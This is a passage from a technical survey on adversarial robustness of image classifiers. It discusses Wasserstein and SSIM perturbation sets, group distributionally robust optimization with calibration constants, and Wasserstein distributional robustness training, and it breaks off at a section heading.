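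The same radius allows much more conspicuous changes. In a uniformly grey image of 1,024 pixels with value 0.5, moving all the mass of one pixel to the next produces a black dot beside a white one. The Wasserstein distance between the two images is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so a radius of 0.1 allows about a hundred such pairs of dots but doesn't allow the image to shift by a whole pixel. The ball is therefore both too narrow and too broad, in the sense that Słowik and Bottou use to describe a faulty substitute for perceptual distance.

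Wong and colleagues presented the Wasserstein distance as naturally covering shifts, rotations and distortions. Hu and colleagues later found that training against Wasserstein attacks rarely helped with shifts, rotations or blur, except for blur on CIFAR-10. They attribute the limited benefit partly to the small radii that adversarial training can handle.

Wong and colleagues also observed that their perturbations followed the outlines of objects, whereas L-infinity perturbations also altered the background. Wu and colleagues traced this to the entropy term, which makes every pixel share its mass evenly with its neighbours. These transfers cancel out in flat regions, but at an edge they move mass from the bright side to the dark side. With an exact projection, the perturbations moved only a few pixels and no longer resembled the image. When Wu and colleagues increased the entropy term in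 their own attack, the perturbations followed the outlines again.

### The SSIM formula

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) to measure how badly processing such as compression had degraded an image. They assumed that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene, and that a loss of structure should therefore count for more than a change in individual pixel values.

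SSIM compares a small patch $x$ of one image with the patch $y$ at the same place in the other. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the average brightness of the patches, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ their covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. Three terms compare brightness, contrast and structure:

$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}.$$

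SSIM is their product. With $C_3 = C_2/2$, the contrast and structure terms merge and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x, y) = l \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}.$$

Identical patches score 1, and patches with opposite patterns can score close to −1. The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is very dark or has very little contrast. Wang and colleagues set $C_1 = (0.01R)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of possible pixel values. For images scaled from 0 to 1, these are 0.0001 and 0.0009.

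The window is 11 by 11 pixels and gives more weight to pixels near its centre, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. It slides over the image one pixel at a time, and the score for the whole image is the average of the scores at all positions.

### Brightening a patch

Take a patch with an average brightness of 0.5 and raise every value by 0.1. The standard deviation stays the same and the pattern is identical, so the contrast and structure terms are both exactly 1. Only the brightness term changes:

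$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.0001}{0.5^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.0001} = \frac{0.6001}{0.6101} \approx 0.984.$$

The patch still scores close to 1, although every value has moved by 0.1, more than three times the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255.

The result depends on the patch's original brightness. Adding the same 0.1 to a dark patch with an average of 0.05 reduces SSIM to about 0.60, because the brightness term depends on the ratio between the patch's average before and after the change. People also notice a given increase in light more easily in the dark.

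Other changes to a patch of average brightness 0.5 give very different scores:

| Change | L-infinity distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Every value raised by 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.984 |
| Noise of 8/255, half up and half down, on a textured patch ($\sigma_x = 0.2$) | 0.031 | 0.988 |
| The same noise on a completely flat patch | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| One-pixel stripes of 0.3 and 0.7, shifted by one pixel | 0.400 | −0.978 |

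The noise lowers SSIM less on the textured patch, where the texture also tends to hide it from a human viewer, than on the flat patch, where it is the only pattern. An SSIM limit of 0.95 on a single patch would therefore allow the brightening, which exceeds the standard L-infinity limit, and forbid the noise on a flat patch, which stays within it.

SSIM handles shifts poorly because its structure term compares pixels at the same position, as the $L_p$ distances do. Shifting fine stripes by one pixel puts light where there was dark, so SSIM drops almost to its minimum even though the two patches show the same texture.

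### SSIM as a perturbation set

SSIM measures similarity, so an attacker's limit is a minimum score, or a maximum for $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$. That quantity is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires the distance from A to C to be no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. For flat patches with brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ is 0.024 between the first two and 0.016 between the last two, a total of about 0.041. Between the first and last it is 0.077, so two small changes can combine into one much larger than their sum. Richter (2011), in *From index to metric*, notes that this violation is common among indices designed to follow human judgements of quality.

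The set of images allowed under an SSIM limit need not be convex either. In a convex set, any blend of two allowed images is also allowed, which is true of L2, L-infinity and Wasserstein balls. Suppose an image consists of 20 flat patches, each scored once for simplicity. Adding noise of 0.1 to the first patch gives an average SSIM of 0.954, and so does adding it to the second patch instead. Averaging these two noisy images puts noise of 0.05 in both patches, and the score falls to 0.926. With a limit of 0.95, both images are allowed but the one halfway between them isn't. This happens because SSIM drops steeply with the first bit of noise on a flat patch and then levels off.

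Non-convexity is a problem for PGD because there may be several nearest allowed images, and a search for one can get stuck at a point that is farther away. The problem is not equally severe everywhere. In *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012) built modified versions of SSIM from its components and proved that they are true metrics, convex in a region around the original image, and quasi-convex, which means that the images within any given limit form a convex set.

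*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) splits SSIM into a brightness term and a combined contrast-and-structure term, and sets a separate limit on each. Multiplying out the fraction in each term turns its limit into a quadratic inequality, and the attack becomes a convex problem. In one example, limits of 0.05 and 0.11 produced an adversarial digit with an SSIM of 0.95.

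Other attacks avoid projection. For example, Rony and colleagues applied their penalty-based method to $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$. They averaged it over the three colour channels because the original SSIM formula covers only greyscale images. The only earlier SSIM attack they knew of did not use gradients and worked without access to the network's internals.

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the $L_p$ limit with one on SSIM and broke adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack succeeded at least about as often as the elastic net attack, which combines L1 and L2 distances, and they report that its images looked better. They also used SSIM to filter out low-quality adversarial images when testing defences. Because of how SSIM is calculated, such a filter can keep a plainly brightened photograph and discard one with faint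 noise in a clear sky.

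## Why can the allowed changes not be handled one subgroup at a time?

Group DRO works with a short list of subpopulations, and a developer can study each one separately before training one model for all. Słowik and Bottou argue that this is impossible for adversarial perturbations because there are far too many of them. They use this comparison as part of their argument that a reliable perceptual distance is needed.

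### A majority and a minority

Słowik and Bottou illustrate group DRO with points from two classes in two populations, a majority and a minority. The line that best separates the classes differs between the populations, but the model can use only one line. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all points, which favours the majority, so the model classifies 97% of the majority correctly but only 58% of the minority. Group DRO minimizes the higher of the two populations' losses, and the model then classifies 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority correctly.

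The paper describes this as an increase in average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%, but that average gives both populations equal weight. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of all cases, ordinary training has higher overall accuracy.

A typical group DRO algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Train the model for a while on the weighted data.
2. Measure the loss of each group.
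3. Increase the weights of the groups with the highest losses.

In the simplest version, each round just adds another copy of the worst group's examples to the training set.

### Worst-case training as reweighting

Theorem 1 of Słowik and Bottou connects the worst-case problem to training on reweighted data. Let $P_1, \dots, P_K$ be the groups and $C_{P_k}(\theta)$ the expected loss on group $k$. Suppose that $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the DRO problem, so that no small change to the parameters lowers the loss of the worst group. If the groups' losses are differentiable there, then some weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$ that add up to 1 satisfy

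$$\lambda_1 \nabla C_{P_1}(\theta^*) + \dots + \lambda_K \nabla C_{P_K}(\theta^*) = 0.$$

This makes $\theta^*$ a stationary point of the average loss on a mixture in which group $k$ has share $\lambda_k$, meaning that the slope of this loss at $\theta^*$ is zero in every direction.

The proof is by contradiction. If no such weights existed, there would be a direction in which a small step lowers the loss of every group. That step would also lower the loss of the worst group, so $\theta^*$ could not be a local minimum.

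However, a stationary point need not be a minimum. The paper gives an example with a single parameter $w$ and two groups whose losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny term that gives each loss a minimum. The larger loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where both are about 0.76. But the average loss peaks at $w = 0$ and falls to about 0.48 at $w = 1$, so gradient descent on this mixture would move away from the DRO solution.

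This cannot happen with convex losses, because all their stationary points are global minima. Słowik and Bottou expect it to be rare in large neural networks too, since the loss surfaces researchers observe during training are nearly flat except in a few directions that curve upwards. In a revised version of the paper published a year later, *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022), they add that a definite answer needs more evidence and a formal framework.

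### Calibration constants and regret

Plain DRO compares the groups' raw losses, which causes trouble when one group is harder than the others. If one group's photographs come from bad cameras, its loss will be the highest whatever the model does. DRO then optimizes for that group alone and may make the model far worse on all the others in return for a small gain. To prevent this, Słowik and Bottou subtract a calibration constant $r_P$ from each loss before taking the maximum:

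$$\min_\theta \max_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} \big( C_P(\theta) - r_P \big).$$

The constant states how much loss is acceptable on the distribution $P$. Equal constants give plain DRO. The paper's preferred choice is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach on $P$ alone,

$$r_P^* = \min_\theta C_P(\theta).$$

The difference $C_P(\theta) - r_P^*$ is the model's regret on $P$, the extra loss from using a shared model there instead of a dedicated one. With these constants, DRO minimizes the largest regret instead of the largest loss.

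Suppose a blurry shape looks the same to the model in two groups of photographs. In group A, the shape is a cat 90% of the time. In group B, which was taken with worse cameras, it is a cat 60% of the time. The model can't tell the two cases apart, so it has to give the same probability of "cat" for both groups. The table shows the resulting cross-entropy losses.

| Method | Probability of "cat" | Loss on A | Loss on B |
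|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated model for each group | 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| DRO with equal constants | 0.60 | 0.551 | 0.673 |
| DRO with constants 0.325 and 0.673 | 0.76 | 0.389 | 0.737 |

With equal constants, the shared model gives the answer that is best for group B, and group A's loss is 0.226 above its minimum. With the calibrated version, each group's loss is only 0.064 above its minimum.

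Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse to Theorem 1. For any mixture of the groups, any local minimum $\theta^*$ of the average loss is also a local minimum of calibrated DRO with the constants $r_P = C_P(\theta^*)$. These constants make every group's calibrated loss zero at $\theta^*$. Reducing the maximum below zero would require lowering every group's loss, which would also lower the average on the mixture.

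Even ordinary training therefore solves a DRO problem, the one for a person who accepts 97% on the majority and 58% on the minority. The mathematics cannot determine which constants are right. Słowik and Bottou write that choosing them amounts to describing which outcome is acceptable, and people may disagree about that.

### A recipe for subpopulations

Słowik and Bottou turn these results into five steps for developers:

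1. Identify the subpopulations at risk.
2. For each one in isolation, find the best performance the chosen kind of model can reach.
3. Decide whether these performances are acceptable. If not, find out why, for instance by checking for missing data or an unsuitable model, and fix the cause before using DRO.
4. Use DRO to build a single model that is not much worse on any subpopulation than the dedicated one, with the values $r_P^*$ as calibration constants.
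5. Deploy the model on a trial basis, examine its worst errors for a subpopulation that the list left out, and start again if there is one.

Step 3 works because $r_P^*$ is the lowest loss that any parameter setting can reach on $P$, so no shared model can do better there. If even the dedicated model performs unacceptably on a subpopulation, DRO cannot help.

Dedicated models can also help with step 4. In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) treat group DRO as a search over all bounded functions rather than over a network's parameters. They prove that the solution is the best predictor for one mixture of the groups, the one where the lowest achievable loss is highest. For the blurry shape, that mixture consists entirely of group B, which is why plain DRO predicts 0.60. Their method trains one model per group and uses these models to calculate the mixture weights. On variations of two tabular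 datasets with a moderate difference in labels between groups, it improved the accuracy of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, by a relative 2.3% to 5.9%.

### Group DRO in large neural networks

A large network can fit its whole training set, and then every group's training loss is close to zero, so reweighting the groups changes little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on two image tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Waterbirds consists of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the smallest group. The table gives the worst group's test accuracy with standard settings and with a strong penalty on large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting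 the training data perfectly.

| Task and setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, group DRO still reached average accuracies of 96.6% and 93.5%. Stopping the training early had a similar effect.

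Small groups also showed larger gaps between training and test results. In one Waterbirds model, the gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a number that the developer tunes. The added term is a calibration constant with a negative sign, and it makes DRO give more weight to groups with little data.

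Słowik and Bottou explain the effect of such penalties by treating them as data augmentation, which replaces each training example with a set of nearby examples. A model that fits the original examples perfectly can still have nonzero loss on the nearby ones, so the group weights matter again.

Reweighting is not always the most effective method. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets. Tree-based models trained only for average performance matched or exceeded group DRO networks on the worst group.

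### Counting the allowed changes

The family behind adversarial training contains one distribution, $P_\varphi$, for every rule $\varphi$ that sends each image to an allowed changed version of itself.

Under the usual L-infinity limit, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values may move up or down by as much as 8 grey levels. If values must be whole levels, each has 17 options, ignoring those too close to black or white to move the full amount. A single image then has

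$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

allowed versions. An L0 limit of ten pixels allows fewer. There are about $10^{23.5}$ ways to choose ten of the 1,024 pixels and $256^{30} \approx 10^{72}$ ways to colour them, so one image has about $10^{96}$ versions.

A rule selects one version of each image, so for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under L-infinity, the number of rules is a 1 followed by about 189 million zeros.

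The allowed changes are hard to handle one subgroup at a time because an image can change in so many separate directions, not because the changes are infinite in number. Słowik and Bottou describe the family as infinite and uncountable, which is true if pixel values can be any real number. Images stored in whole levels allow only a finite number of rules, and Theorem 1 would then be enough. Even an uncountable family can sometimes be handled by sampling. Brightening photographs by some fixed amount between 0 and 0.1 gives uncountably many rules, but a developer could train dedicated models for a few amounts in that range and expect similar losses in between. Sampling is impractical when 3,072 values can vary independently, since even two settings per value give about $10^{925}$ combinations.

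### Theorem 2 and tightness

The proof of Theorem 1 does not work as it stands for an infinite family, because there may be a sequence of mixtures whose slope at $\theta^*$ approaches zero without the mixtures converging to any distribution. Słowik and Bottou give the example of all bell curves of the same width, centred anywhere on the number line. Mixing them evenly over wider and wider intervals gives a sequence with no limit, because no distribution is uniform over the whole line.

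Theorem 2 excludes this by requiring the family to be tight. A family is tight if, for any $\eta > 0$, a single closed and bounded region contains at least $1 - \eta$ of the probability of every distribution in the family. The bell-curve family is not tight because some curves lie outside any such region. Images satisfy the condition trivially. Every CIFAR-10 image lies in the box $[0,1]^{3072}$, so the box contains all of the probability of every $P_\varphi$.

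For a tight family, a DRO local minimum is again a stationary point of the average loss on a single distribution, either a mixture of distributions from the family or a limit of such mixtures. The theorem also requires the gradient of the loss to be bounded and to vary continuously with the image. Many image networks do not strictly meet this condition, because they are built from units with a kink in their response, and the gradient jumps at the kink.

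Drawing an image from a mixture of the distributions $P_\varphi$ means picking a photograph and applying one of the rules, chosen at random. Theorem 2 therefore suggests that some random way of altering the training images would make an ordinarily trained model robust. Słowik and Bottou ask whether adversarial examples would disappear "if only we had the right examples to start with". They answer that the right examples depend on every detail of the problem, including the changes the perturbation set allows and the calibration constants.

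The choice of mixture matters a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise within the radius, which is one mixture from the family, did little to protect against attacks.

### Why adversarial training is still possible

Adversarial training does not have to go through the rules one by one, because the maximum over all rules splits into a separate maximum for each example:

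$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, \varphi(x), y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The left side cannot be larger than the right, because no rule can give an example a higher loss than its worst allowed version has. The two sides are equal because one of the rules sends every example to its worst allowed version. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses this rule to show that the adversarial loss on a distribution equals the ordinary loss on the distribution that the rule produces.

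Suppose there are two images with three allowed versions each. The losses are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for the first image's versions and 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 for the second's. A rule picks one version of each image, so there are nine rules. The worst rule picks the version with the highest loss for each image, which gives an average loss of $(0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 1.0$. Finding it takes six loss values, three per image. With 50,000 images, the same method takes 150,000 loss values, while there are $3^{50000}$ rules.

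The split depends on a few conditions:

- Each example must have its own limit. If the attacker has to add the same pattern to every image, or has a total budget to share among them, the choice for one image restricts the choice for another.
- The rule must be free to treat the same image differently when it occurs with two different labels.
- A worst version must exist, and choosing it for every image must produce a rule to which probability theory applies (a measurable one).

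Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the last condition holds if the loss is upper semi-continuous in the image, meaning that it may jump up at a single point but not down. The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary network has no jumps, so it qualifies. For such losses, they show that the attacker gains nothing from choosing changes at random, or from redistributing each class's probability in any other way that moves none of it further than $\varepsilon$. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that a measurable worst-case rule also exists in a problem built on the squared distributional Wasserstein distance.

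In practice, projected gradient descent only approximates the worst version of each image, but the number of searches grows with the number of images, not the number of rules.

### What the developer loses

The split finds the changes that are worst for the current model. It does not give $r_{P_\varphi}^*$, the lowest loss that a model trained only for the rule $\varphi$ could reach, and nobody can train a separate model for each rule. Step 2 of the recipe is therefore impossible for perturbations, and so is checking in step 3 whether the achievable losses are acceptable.

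The standard formula for adversarial training subtracts nothing from the loss, so it amounts to DRO with equal constants. That is reasonable if the allowed changes leave every image as easy to recognise as before, which a reliable perceptual distance could ensure. Changes that make images harder for people to recognise can dominate the maximum, as the bad cameras did. Słowik and Bottou mention dithering, which imitates shades with patterns of dots and may occasionally add enough noise to affect what a person sees. They argue that such cases need calibration constants, but there is no practical way to measure them.

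Even if somebody supplied the constants, most choices would destroy the split. The attacker would have to solve

$$\max_\varphi \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, \varphi(x), y)\big] - r_\varphi \Big),$$

which separates into one problem per example only if $r_\varphi$ is itself an average over examples. The value $r_{P_\varphi}^*$ generally isn't, because the dedicated model must use the same parameters for all images. Minimizing regret, which is straightforward for two groups, therefore loses the shortcut that makes adversarial training affordable.

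A separate constant for each changed image would keep the shortcut. The attacker would maximize $L(\theta, x', y) - r(x, x')$ for each image, where $r(x, x')$ is how much harder the change makes the image for a person. But computing $r$ for every possible $x'$ would require much the same knowledge of human vision as computing a perceptual distance.

Słowik and Bottou say little more about calibration in their 2022 version. They cite an older proposal to set the constants according to the variance of the quantity the model predicts, and mention the min-max regret method of Guillaume and Dubois (2020) as a related approach. They repeat the warning about robust training without a reliable perceptual distance, but conclude more mildly that, although DRO has helped against adversarial examples, it may not be a complete solution without a precise account of which images people cannot tell apart.

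### What a model trained for one rule would show

A developer could still pick a single rule and train a model for it. How much this would reveal depends on the rule.

Suppose the rule adds the same faint pattern to every image. A dedicated model can learn to ignore or subtract it, so its loss will be about the same as on clean images, even if the pattern makes an ordinary model misclassify every image.

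Other rules make the task easier, for example by adding faint horizontal stripes to every cat and vertical stripes to every dog. A model trained only on these images can read the label from the stripes and reach a loss close to zero without recognising either animal. If a second rule swaps the stripes, that model gets every image wrong. The best achievable loss is close to zero under each rule, but that doesn't show whether one model can handle both. A network can also learn to read labels from the changes when a developer trains it on saved images from an attack on another network, because the attack uses the labels to choose its changes.

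A high loss for the dedicated model is more informative, because every robust model's worst-case loss must be at least as high. If a rule turns many cats and dogs into the same intermediate images, for example, no model can separate them. The rule that changes nothing also belongs to the family, and its dedicated model is an ordinary network trained on clean images. The best achievable adversarial loss can therefore never be lower than the best achievable ordinary loss, as *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) points out. On clean images, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is 7.9 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary one.

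### The hardest distribution

We would learn little from the dedicated models for most rules, so losing them matters less than the recipe suggests. The informative rule is the one whose dedicated model has the highest loss. For two classes and a classifier of unlimited flexibility, Pydi and Jog treat the attacker and the classifier as players in a game. They prove that the attacker can produce a particular pair of distributions, one for each class, for which the best classifier's error equals the lowest worst-case error any classifier can guarantee. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) states that some classifier and some attack reach this value exactly, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes a similar theorem for the smoother losses used in training.

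If both classes are equally common, earlier work that Pydi and Jog review gives the value as

$$R_\varepsilon^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - D_\varepsilon(p_0, p_1)\big).$$

$D_\varepsilon$ is the lowest average score possible when the examples of one class are matched with those of the other. A pair scores 1 if its examples are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and 0 otherwise. Two examples within $2\varepsilon$ of each other are a problem because the attacker can move both to a point between them.

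Suppose there are cats at positions 0 and 1 on a line and dogs at 1.5 and 4, all equally common, and an attacker can move each animal by up to 0.3. The cat at 1 and the dog at 1.5 are 0.5 apart, so the attacker can move both to 1.25, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. The other two animals are too far apart to confuse. So $D_\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the lowest possible worst-case error is 0.25.

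This calculation gives a developer a floor for the whole family without a dedicated model. For natural images, the floor is often too low to help the developer estimate what loss a network trained on limited data can reach. Two CIFAR-10 photographs of different objects nearly always differ by more than 16/255 in at least one of their 3,072 values. The floor for these photographs at a radius of 8/255 is therefore at or close to zero, yet the network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

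### Using groups and perturbations together

Developers can still use group DRO with the attack nested inside it. The outer maximum is taken over a short list of groups, and the inner maximum is taken over the allowed changes to each image. Some researchers treat a few attack types as the groups, but each type contains too many changes to train on separately.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, use the classes as groups. They observed that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was much more robust on automobiles than on cats, although an ordinarily trained network was about equally accurate on all classes without an attack. Their training problem is

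$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{c} q_c \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_c}\Big[\max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where $q_c$ is the weight of class $c$. In each training step the method attacks the images, computes the worst weights for the current batch and then updates the network. The weights must stay within a set distance of equal weights, because unlimited reweighting tends to make DRO too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues report that two passes through the data were enough to make a robust but uneven network fairer without lowering its overall clean or robust accuracy.

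Step 2 of the recipe doesn't produce useful calibration constants for these groups, even though there are only ten, because each group is a single class. A model trained only on cats can answer "cat" every time and reach zero loss under any attack. For dedicated models to give useful constants, each group must contain several classes, as a group of all photographs from one camera would.

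## What does training against a Wasserstein ball of distributions guarantee?

Adversarial training limits how far each image may move, while training against a Wasserstein ball limits how far the whole distribution of examples may move, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. For some networks, the Wasserstein method gives a proven upper limit on the average loss under attack. But the proof covers only small changes, and it depends on a distance between images that somebody has to choose.

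### Moving probability between examples

The distributional Wasserstein distance applies the formula of the image Wasserstein distance to whole distributions, with examples in place of pixels and probability in place of brightness. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of the data and $P$ some other distribution. A coupling $\pi$ is a plan that states how much probability moves from each example $(x, y)$ of $\mathcal{D}$ to each example $(x', y')$ of $P$. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

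$$W_c(P, \mathcal{D}) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big].$$

The ground cost $c$ is the price of turning one example into another. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the squared L2 distance between the images in their main experiments:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases}\|x - x'\|_2^2 & \text{if } y = y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y \neq y'.\end{cases}$$

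The infinite transport cost prevents the attacker from changing labels. If an attacker changes one photograph out of ten by an L2 distance of 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the transport cost is $0.5^2/10 = 0.025$.

The Wasserstein distance adds up costs over the dataset, and only the ground cost compares one image with another. It is therefore misleading to say that Sinha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure perceptual similarity. With squared L2 as the ground cost, shifting a photograph by one pixel counts as just as large a change as it does under L2. The method has the same mismatch with human vision as L2, so it doesn't supply the reliable perceptual distance that Słowik and Bottou ask for.

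### Ten images and an average budget

Suppose a test set has ten images and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. A per-image attacker can move every image by up to 0.1. A distributional attacker only has to keep the average movement within 0.1, so it can move one image by 1.0 and leave the other nine unchanged.

The distributional attacker can fool more images by using its budget on those closest to a misclassified point. Suppose that for five of the ten images, the distances to the nearest misclassified point are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and that for each of the other five the distance is 0.60. The per-image attacker can fool only the first image. The distributional attacker can fool the first five, because their distances add up to 0.95 and the total budget is 1.0.

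The order-$p$ Wasserstein distance averages the $p$-th powers of the distances moved and then takes the $p$-th root, so higher orders penalize long moves more heavily. The table assumes that each image moves as a whole.

| Order | What must stay below 0.1 | Furthest move of a single image | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance | 1.0 | 5 |
| 2 | Root-mean-square distance | 0.32 | 3 |
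| Infinity | Largest distance | 0.1 | 1 |

At order infinity, no part of the probability may move further than the radius of the ball. The worst distribution therefore moves each image to the worst point within that radius of it, so training against it is ordinary adversarial training. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, state this equivalence with the formula of Mądry and colleagues. The order controls how unevenly the attacker may treat different images. It is separate from the choice of L2 or L-infinity as the ground distance, which controls how unevenly the attacker may treat the pixels of one image.

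Below order infinity, the ball always contains distributions in which some images no longer match their labels. For example, with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the L-infinity distance, order 2 and a budget of 8/255, the attacker could turn 39 photographs uniformly grey, which changes each colour value by at most 0.5, and leave the rest alone. That affects only 0.4% of the test set, but the attacker could instead move a tenth of the images by about 25/255 each, roughly three times the usual radius.

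### Families that only reweight examples

Many DRO methods define the family with an f-divergence, which compares how probable each example is under two distributions. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose each of ten images has probability 0.1, and a model has a loss of 2.0 on one of them and 0.1 on the others. The average loss is 0.29. An adversary who raises the hard image's probability to 0.3 and lowers the others equally increases the average loss to 0.67, at a divergence of about 0.15 from the original distribution.

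This adversary cannot produce a new image, because even brightening one photograph by a single step out of 255 gives an image with probability zero in the original data, which makes the divergence infinite. The chi-squared divergence, another common choice, also becomes infinite. A ball under either divergence therefore contains no adversarial examples except any already in the dataset. Such a ball suits problems like group DRO, where the examples are fixed and only their shares are uncertain.

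The Wasserstein distance behaves in nearly the opposite way. Brightening a photograph slightly adds almost nothing to the distance, but making a hard photograph more common means turning other photographs of the same class into it, and each of these changes counts for the full distance between the two photographs.

### Replacing the budget with a price

Sinha and colleagues start from the problem

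$$\min_\theta \;\max_{P:\,W_c(P,\mathcal{D}) \le \rho}\; \mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta, x, y)],$$

where $\rho$ is the budget. The inner maximum is hard for a neural network. The images share one budget, so the maximum does not split into separate problems as it does in adversarial training.

They therefore drop the budget and charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost. The worst distribution then does split:

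$$\max_P \Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta, x, y)] - \gamma W_c(P, \mathcal{D})\Big\} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta, x, y)\big],$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta, x, y) = \max_{x'} \Big\{L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\|x' - x\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

Choosing a distribution and a transport plan amounts to choosing a destination for each example. The attacker's score is the average loss at these destinations minus $\gamma$ times the average transport cost. Because the examples share no transport budget, the attacker can search around each one separately.

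The original problem is related to this one by a duality theorem:

$$\max_{P:\,W_c(P,\mathcal{D}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[L] = \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi_\gamma]\Big\}.$$

A higher penalty on moving the images corresponds to a smaller radius for the Wasserstein ball. The developer sets the penalty and finds out afterwards how far the images moved.

### Why a high price makes the search easy

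Finding the worst change to an image is usually hard because the loss can have many separate peaks. A high enough price leaves only one. Suppose that when the image moves a distance $t$ in some direction, the loss rises by $gt + \tfrac{K}{2}t^2$, where $g$ is the slope and $K$ the curvature. After the penalty, the attacker's gain is

$$gt - \Big(\gamma - \frac{K}{2}\Big)t^2.$$

If $\gamma$ is greater than $K/2$, this is a downward-opening parabola that peaks at $t = g/(2\gamma - K)$. For $g = 1$ and $K = 2$, the peak is at $t = 0.1$ when $\gamma = 6$ and at $t = 0.5$ when $\gamma = 2$. When $\gamma$ is 1 or less, there is no peak, and the gain keeps rising until the image reaches the edge of the allowed pixel range.

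The argument for a parabola also holds for a real loss if the loss is smooth, meaning that its curvature never exceeds some fixed $K$. When the penalty weight is large enough, the penalized loss is strongly concave, so it curves downwards in every direction. It therefore has one peak, which gradient ascent from the original image approaches quickly.

This rules out ReLU, a common network unit whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. The slope jumps at the kink at zero, so the curvature has no upper limit. Sinha and colleagues prove that the exact search is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They use exponential linear units (ELUs) instead, which replace the kink with a smooth curve.

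Training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack follows the gradient of the loss minus the penalty. It needs no projection, because the penalty keeps the image close to its starting point. The experiments used 15 steps per attack. For smooth losses and a large enough penalty weight, Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point of the penalized problem at the same rate as ordinary training approaches one of its own loss. Inexact searches for the worst change add an error that stays the same however many updates are made. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as without an attack, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

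### The certificate

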